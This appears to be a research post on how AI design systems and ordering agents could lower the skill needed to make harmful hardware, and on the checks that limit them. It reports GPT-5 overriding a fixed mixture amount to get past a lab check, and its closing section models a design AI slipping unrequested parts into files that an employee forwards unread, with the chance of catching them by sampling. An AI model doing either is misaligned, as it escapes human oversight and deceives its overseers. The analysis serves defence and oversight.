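In this example the redesign helps much more than the advice. The difference matters less for a novice who keeps trying, who would need about nine attempts on average with the original design and two with the simplified one. Nine attempts at a small printed part might take an evening and some plastic, but most amateurs could not manage nine attempts at a large casting.

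Manufacturing also offers more ways to hand skilled work to other people or machines. A 3D printer needs some setup, but its owner does not have to guide the nozzle, and a contract shop employs its own machinists. Laboratories are starting to change in the same way. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, writes that automated laboratories such as AutoDNA in Shanghai reduce the practical skill their users need, although people built and stocked AutoDNA and dealt with some of its breakdowns.

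The laboratory trials may understate how much an AI design system could help an unskilled person who has a printer or can pay a shop. Human designers already simplify harmful products on purpose, as with the FGC-9, a gun designed for unskilled makers. Zhang and colleagues observed that novices got worse answers with the models than the models produced alone. A finished drawing avoids some of this trouble, because someone who downloads a complete design does not need to know which questions to ask. A novice can also often check a metal or plastic part with a ruler or a gauge, whereas a failed biological experiment may look much like a successful one until someone tests it.

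However, ordinary design for manufacture aims at low cost in a factory, which can make a product harder for an amateur to produce. When Acorn replaced two aluminium bars in its laser device with a single plastic structure, the device became easier to assemble, but the new part was more complicated to make. Merging parts often shifts the skill required from assembly to mould-making. To get the full benefit shown in the table, a system would have to design specifically for unskilled makers, as the FGC-9's designer did.

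A contract shop can supply the skill that a customer lacks, but the customer must know how to order the part, and the shop must accept the job. Its machinists may recognise what they are making and can refuse the work. Someone with a printer at home avoids that check but must do any finishing, fitting and testing themselves. The aerospike engine that Noyron designed went through five organisations between the printer and the end of the test, and a beginner could not have done that work at home from a drawing.

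There appears to be no published trial of this kind for hardware. The AI-designed devices built so far show that a design can work, but most of their builders were professionals, and nobody gave the same job to a comparison group without AI. Such a trial would probably be simpler and safer than one in biology. Researchers could ask novices to make a small pump, randomly giving half an ordinary design and half one simplified for beginners. Within each half, they could give some people AI advice and others only the internet, then count the pumps that held pressure.

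With about 160 people, this trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the simplified design raised success from 20% to 40%. The comparison would also help decide what to restrict. If novices with the simplified design did equally well with or without an AI adviser, restricting models' answers to users would do little to stop people from making a harmful product once a simplified design was public.

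## When the design system can also order and build

A novice who cannot make the housing for a water pump can pay a shop to make it. An AI system can do the same if someone gives it a way to pay. The shop may hardly notice that the customer is an AI, because many manufacturers already sell custom parts through websites that need only a file and a payment.

### From file to part

Xometry, which passes orders to a network of independent workshops, lists six steps between a design file and a finished part. The last column of the table adds who could stop the pump housing from being made at each step.

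| Step | What happens | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | The customer submits a CAD file | The customer |
| Instant quote | Software gives a price, a delivery time and comments on manufacturability | The customer |
| Order | The customer chooses a production tier and pays | Whoever controls the payment card |
| Order review | Xometry's experts check that a workshop can make the part | The experts |
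| Production | A workshop in the network makes the part | The workshop's staff |
| Shipping | The part arrives | The recipient, who can decline to use it |

An agent acting for the customer could take over the first three steps, leaving the manufacturer's staff as the only people who see the design before the part is made.

SendCutSend, which works mostly with sheet and plate in its own factories, is even faster. According to Autodesk's *SendCutSend Makes Manufacturing Easy and Accessible for Everyone*, a customer uploads a file, gets an instant quote, adds options such as bending or powder coating, and buys with a click. The part ships within a couple of days.

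After the customer orders, SendCutSend checks whether it can make each part. If every file passes, the order goes to production. Otherwise the company puts the order on hold and its support team asks for a new file, which can add a day or more. The common faults are physical and unrelated to what the part is for. A loose shape in the middle of a sign will drop out during cutting, a router with a 0.125-inch bit cannot cut a smaller hole, and a flange can be too short for the bending machine to grip.

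*Autodesk Opens Fusion to AI Agents as SendCutSend Banks $110 Million* (2026), a trade blog article, reports that people still carry out this review at both companies. It also reports that SendCutSend's orders reach the shop floor within seconds of checkout, which would leave little time for anyone to review them. At Xometry, at least, an expert should see even a perfect file before production. But the expert checks whether a workshop can make the part, so a dangerous part can pass as easily as a harmless one.

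### Agents at the checkout

AI agents can now handle much of this process. In May 2026, Autodesk gave outside agents an official way to work inside its CAD program Fusion. SendCutSend publishes three files for agents and updates them daily: a plain-language ordering guide, a catalogue of 178 materials, 151 hardware items and 25 finishes, and a set of tolerances and bending limits. The third file is design-for-manufacture knowledge that any model can read for free.

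Manufacturers have been slower to let AI agents place orders. Fractory, another manufacturing platform, is building a connection for AI agents and inviting customers to join a waiting list. The trade blog took Xometry's index of documents for AI agents as a sign that the company expects many such agents. But Xometry's introduction for developers describes a way for workshops to access the jobs they have accepted, which does not help a buyer's agent place an order. Xometry's ordinary service connects to corporate purchasing systems such as SAP and Coupa, so an agent with access to one of those might be able to order through it.

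Intermediaries are filling the gap. Drio's *Agent Fabrication Network (UFP) MCP server* describes a service that lets an agent buy custom parts from several manufacturers. For the pump housing, it would work like this:

1. The agent submits the design file, and the service returns ranked offers with prices and delivery times.
2. The agent narrows the offers by material, deadline, budget or country.
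3. The user picks an offer, and the agent creates an order and gives the user a payment link.
4. The user pays, and the service places the order with the manufacturer automatically.
5. If the manufacturer has a question, the agent sends back the user's answer.

The main human decision here is whether to pay, and the user can make it without opening the file. The service tells agents to confirm answers with the user before sending them, but an agent could fail to follow this instruction.

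Other services let agents buy ready-made goods, which for the pump would include its bolts and seals. Zinc's *How to Buy Products Online with AI* distinguishes assisted checkout, where software fills in the form and a person clicks to buy, from agentic purchasing, where software also completes the payment. Zinc sells agentic purchasing for retailers including Amazon and Walmart. Stripe's *Sell through agents as a SaaS platform* describes an arrangement in which the buyer completes the checkout and the seller's platform can approve the order before it becomes final. Stripe also supports a standard, set out in its *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, for passing payment tokens between buyers, agents and businesses, which lets an agent pay without holding the card details.

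In September 2026, one user reported giving GPT-6 Astra, a general model, a credit card and having it source, model and order the parts for a music controller. By this account, the model went from an idea to a paid order with the user's permission but without a person doing the shopping. The report is the user's own, and one success doesn't show how often such projects work.

With a printer at home, there is no need to place an order or have a reviewer check the design. In *Design physical products with AI*, earthtojake offers a free plugin that lets agents such as Claude Code and Codex design a part, measure its walls and overhangs, convert it into printer instructions and send it to a Bambu Lab printer. *AI Agent 3D Printing Project Shows Automated Printer Control* (Stevenson, 2026) describes similar open-source tools for a Flashforge printer. The owner still has to load the plastic and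 take out the finished part, but nobody outside the house needs to see the design.

### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

The best-documented case of a language model directing machines comes from biology. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents and chemicals instead of in living cells. The test protein glows green, so its quantity is easy to measure.

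GPT-5 chose recipes to test on plates, which are plastic trays with 384 small wells. Each plate tested 78 recipes four times. A program checked that the design followed the required layout and used only available ingredients in permitted amounts. Other software then turned the design into instructions for the robots, which mixed the ingredients, incubated them and measured the protein. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next round.

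| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | GPT-5 began with only what it had learned in training |
| 1 | 32 | It used the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | Staff began adding ingredients that it had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | It gained a computer, internet access, the best published recipe and more detailed data; staff also improved the DNA and cell extract |
| 4 | 62 | It continued in much the same way |
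| 5 | 128 | Staff selected designs by grading GPT-5's reasoning |

These rounds used 480 plates. The whole project used more than 580 and tested about 36,000 recipes in six months. The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe. It also produced 27% more protein per litre. Those figures come from reactions that staff tested by hand in small tubes, because the reactions yielded far less on the robots' plates.

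GPT-5 could direct the robots but relied on the staff to buy ingredients. It suggested so many new ones that the staff asked it to rank them, then bought those they could find commercially. Several ended up in the best recipes. The staff also wrote all the robots' underlying procedures, so GPT-5 could vary the recipe but not invent new ways to use the equipment.

Performance jumped in round 3, when GPT-5 received new information and new tools along with better materials, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of extra knowledge from that of extra access. But the laboratory let GPT-5 test its ideas and learn from the results, which a model that only writes recipes cannot do.

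Of 480 plates, only two (about 0.4%) had flaws that the automatic check missed. In one, GPT-5 tried to override the fixed amount of a base mixture to make room for other ingredients, and the wells went over their volume limit. The staff later changed the check to prevent this. In the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in every well, so the reactions produced no protein.

The second plate is more instructive because the robots could carry out the design even though it was useless. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that the check ensured the equipment could physically run each experiment. A manufacturability check is similarly limited to showing that a design can be made, not that it will be useful. The paper also notes that improving the procedures and handling the ingredients still required human oversight.

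### Comparing knowledge with permission

Permission to order usually adds more leverage than further manufacturing knowledge, but this depends on how much the system already knows. In the earlier toy example, a system that could order 20 parts got 6 usable ones at a build rate of 30% and 18 at 90%. At 90%, perfect knowledge would add at most 2 more, while doubling the budget would add 18. At 30%, learning enough to reach a build rate of 90% or higher would add at least 12, while doubling the budget would add only 6. If the system cannot order parts, more knowledge does not increase the number of usable parts it gets.

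Current models are probably somewhere between those two build rates for simple parts, and published files like SendCutSend's should move them towards the higher one. The knowledge is also getting easier to obtain, but a person still has to decide to give the system a payment card.

A system that can order parts can also learn from its orders. SendCutSend's support team will ask for changes if a flange is too short, and the system can learn from a part that arrives warped. Going from knowledge to ordering is harder, because knowing the minimum flange length doesn't give a system a payment card unless its good work persuades somebody to provide one. Learning by ordering is slow, however. At a build rate of 30%, a system needs 3.3 attempts on average for each usable part, or about 13 days if each attempt takes four. At 90%, it needs 1.1 attempts and between four and five days. The trade blog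 adds that a coding agent's failures are free, while a hardware agent's use up material, machine time and freight.

Manufacturing knowledge also reduces how often the manufacturer's staff contact the customer. Suppose a system submits 100 files and the manufacturer catches every part it cannot make. If the build rate rises from 30% to 90%, the number of files that support staff write to the customer about falls from 70 to 10. As with rounds of redesign, fewer messages mean fewer chances for someone to wonder what a part is for.

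A design system with permission to order parts doesn't need someone to approve each one, but it is still far from having power over the world, because most of the work that follows needs people. A bracket does very little on its own, and someone has to assemble a pump and connect it to a water supply. Spending well is also difficult, and Claude's shop lost money in Anthropic's Project Vend.

### Cards, customers and refused jobs

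A spending limit is the simplest safeguard because it works without anyone understanding the design. If parts cost $10 each, a card with a $200 limit buys at most 20, however much design knowledge the system has. A limit works less well when a few cheap parts, such as weapon components, could do serious harm. There appear to be no public figures on how many people set such limits for their agents, or how many read an order before paying.

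Manufacturers can check who their customers are, but the ordering system often keeps that information from the people who make the part. Xometry gives each job an internal number that does not identify the customer or the final project. Drio's listing says its fabrication service answers manufacturers from its own account, without sharing the user's contact details. Confidentiality protects honest customers from having their designs copied, but a machinist who sees only a metal part and a job number may be less likely to recognise a suspicious order.

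Export screening is the best-documented check on what a part is. When in doubt, Xometry treats a job as controlled military work. It contacts the customer if the markings on a drawing are unclear, and says it never sends clearly identified military work to workshops outside the scheme. This policy relies heavily on what the customer writes on the drawing. If an agent left off the markings because nobody told it to add them, staff would have to judge the part from its shape.

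Sellers do not always follow export law. An order in the Federal Register (2023) renewed the suspension of export privileges for three companies at one address in Wilmington, North Carolina: Quicksilver Manufacturing, Rapid Cut and US Prototype. The Commerce Department first suspended the privileges in June 2022, after finding evidence that the companies had sent controlled designs to China for 3D printing without permission. Investigators later found unlicensed exports of specifications for firearm components and space equipment, and many more suspected violations between 2017 and 2022. According to the companies, Rapid Cut earned commission by selling a Chinese manufacturer's services in North America.

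This single investigation can't show how common such failures are. But an agent looking for the cheapest quote could send a controlled drawing to a seller like this without anyone intending to break the law. The ban also shows how a government can limit what people order without restricting anyone's knowledge. In 2023 the department narrowed the ban to items on its control list, so the companies could resume exporting ordinary parts.

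A manufacturer can also turn down a job because of what it thinks the part is for. SendCutSend's listed reasons for holding an order are about whether it can make the part and whether the part will survive shipping. Staff may well refuse an obvious weapon part, but no public count shows how often this happens. An expert who spots a thin wall in a pump housing may not know whether the pump is going to a farm or a weapons plant.

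The model can also refuse. OpenAI reports that it trained GPT-6 Astra to respect safety and security boundaries, and that it uses automated checks to block harmful responses. These measures protect against some misuse. They help less against a takeover, because a misaligned model might not restrain itself. Other models that people could use to order parts may also lack these protections.

### Files that nobody reads

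Suppose a company follows the engineers' recommendation to keep its pump-design AI design-only, but an employee forwards every file to an ordering agent without opening it. The AI still cannot buy anything, but each file it produces is made into a physical part. The employee's forwarding is now part of the AI's output channel, which gives the AI much of the leverage of a system with its own payment card.

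The design system does not see the quotes, cannot choose the delivery address, and learns how the parts turned out only if someone tells it. The ordering agent may also ask why a pump company needs a particular part, if anyone has told it what the company makes.

The file format affects how much the designer controls. The fabrication service in Drio's listing accepts files that store a specification along with the shape, and it applies that specification unless the user states a different one. An employee who forwards files unread will seldom state one, so the designer's choices usually stand. Drawings can also contain notes. A shop reads "remove sharp edges" as an instruction, and an ordering agent might treat a note about quantity or delivery the same way. If the software passed on only the geometry and a person set the quantity and address, the designer could not influence the order in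 either of these ways.

Even occasional reading helps a lot. Suppose the designer slips 20 parts that nobody requested into a year's files, and the employee opens one file in ten at random. If she recognises an unrequested part whenever she sees one, the chance that all 20 get past her is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

so she has an 88% chance of catching at least one. If there is only one such part, she has just a 10% chance of catching it. An unwanted feature inside a pump that the company did request would be harder still to spot, because the file looks like the one she expected.
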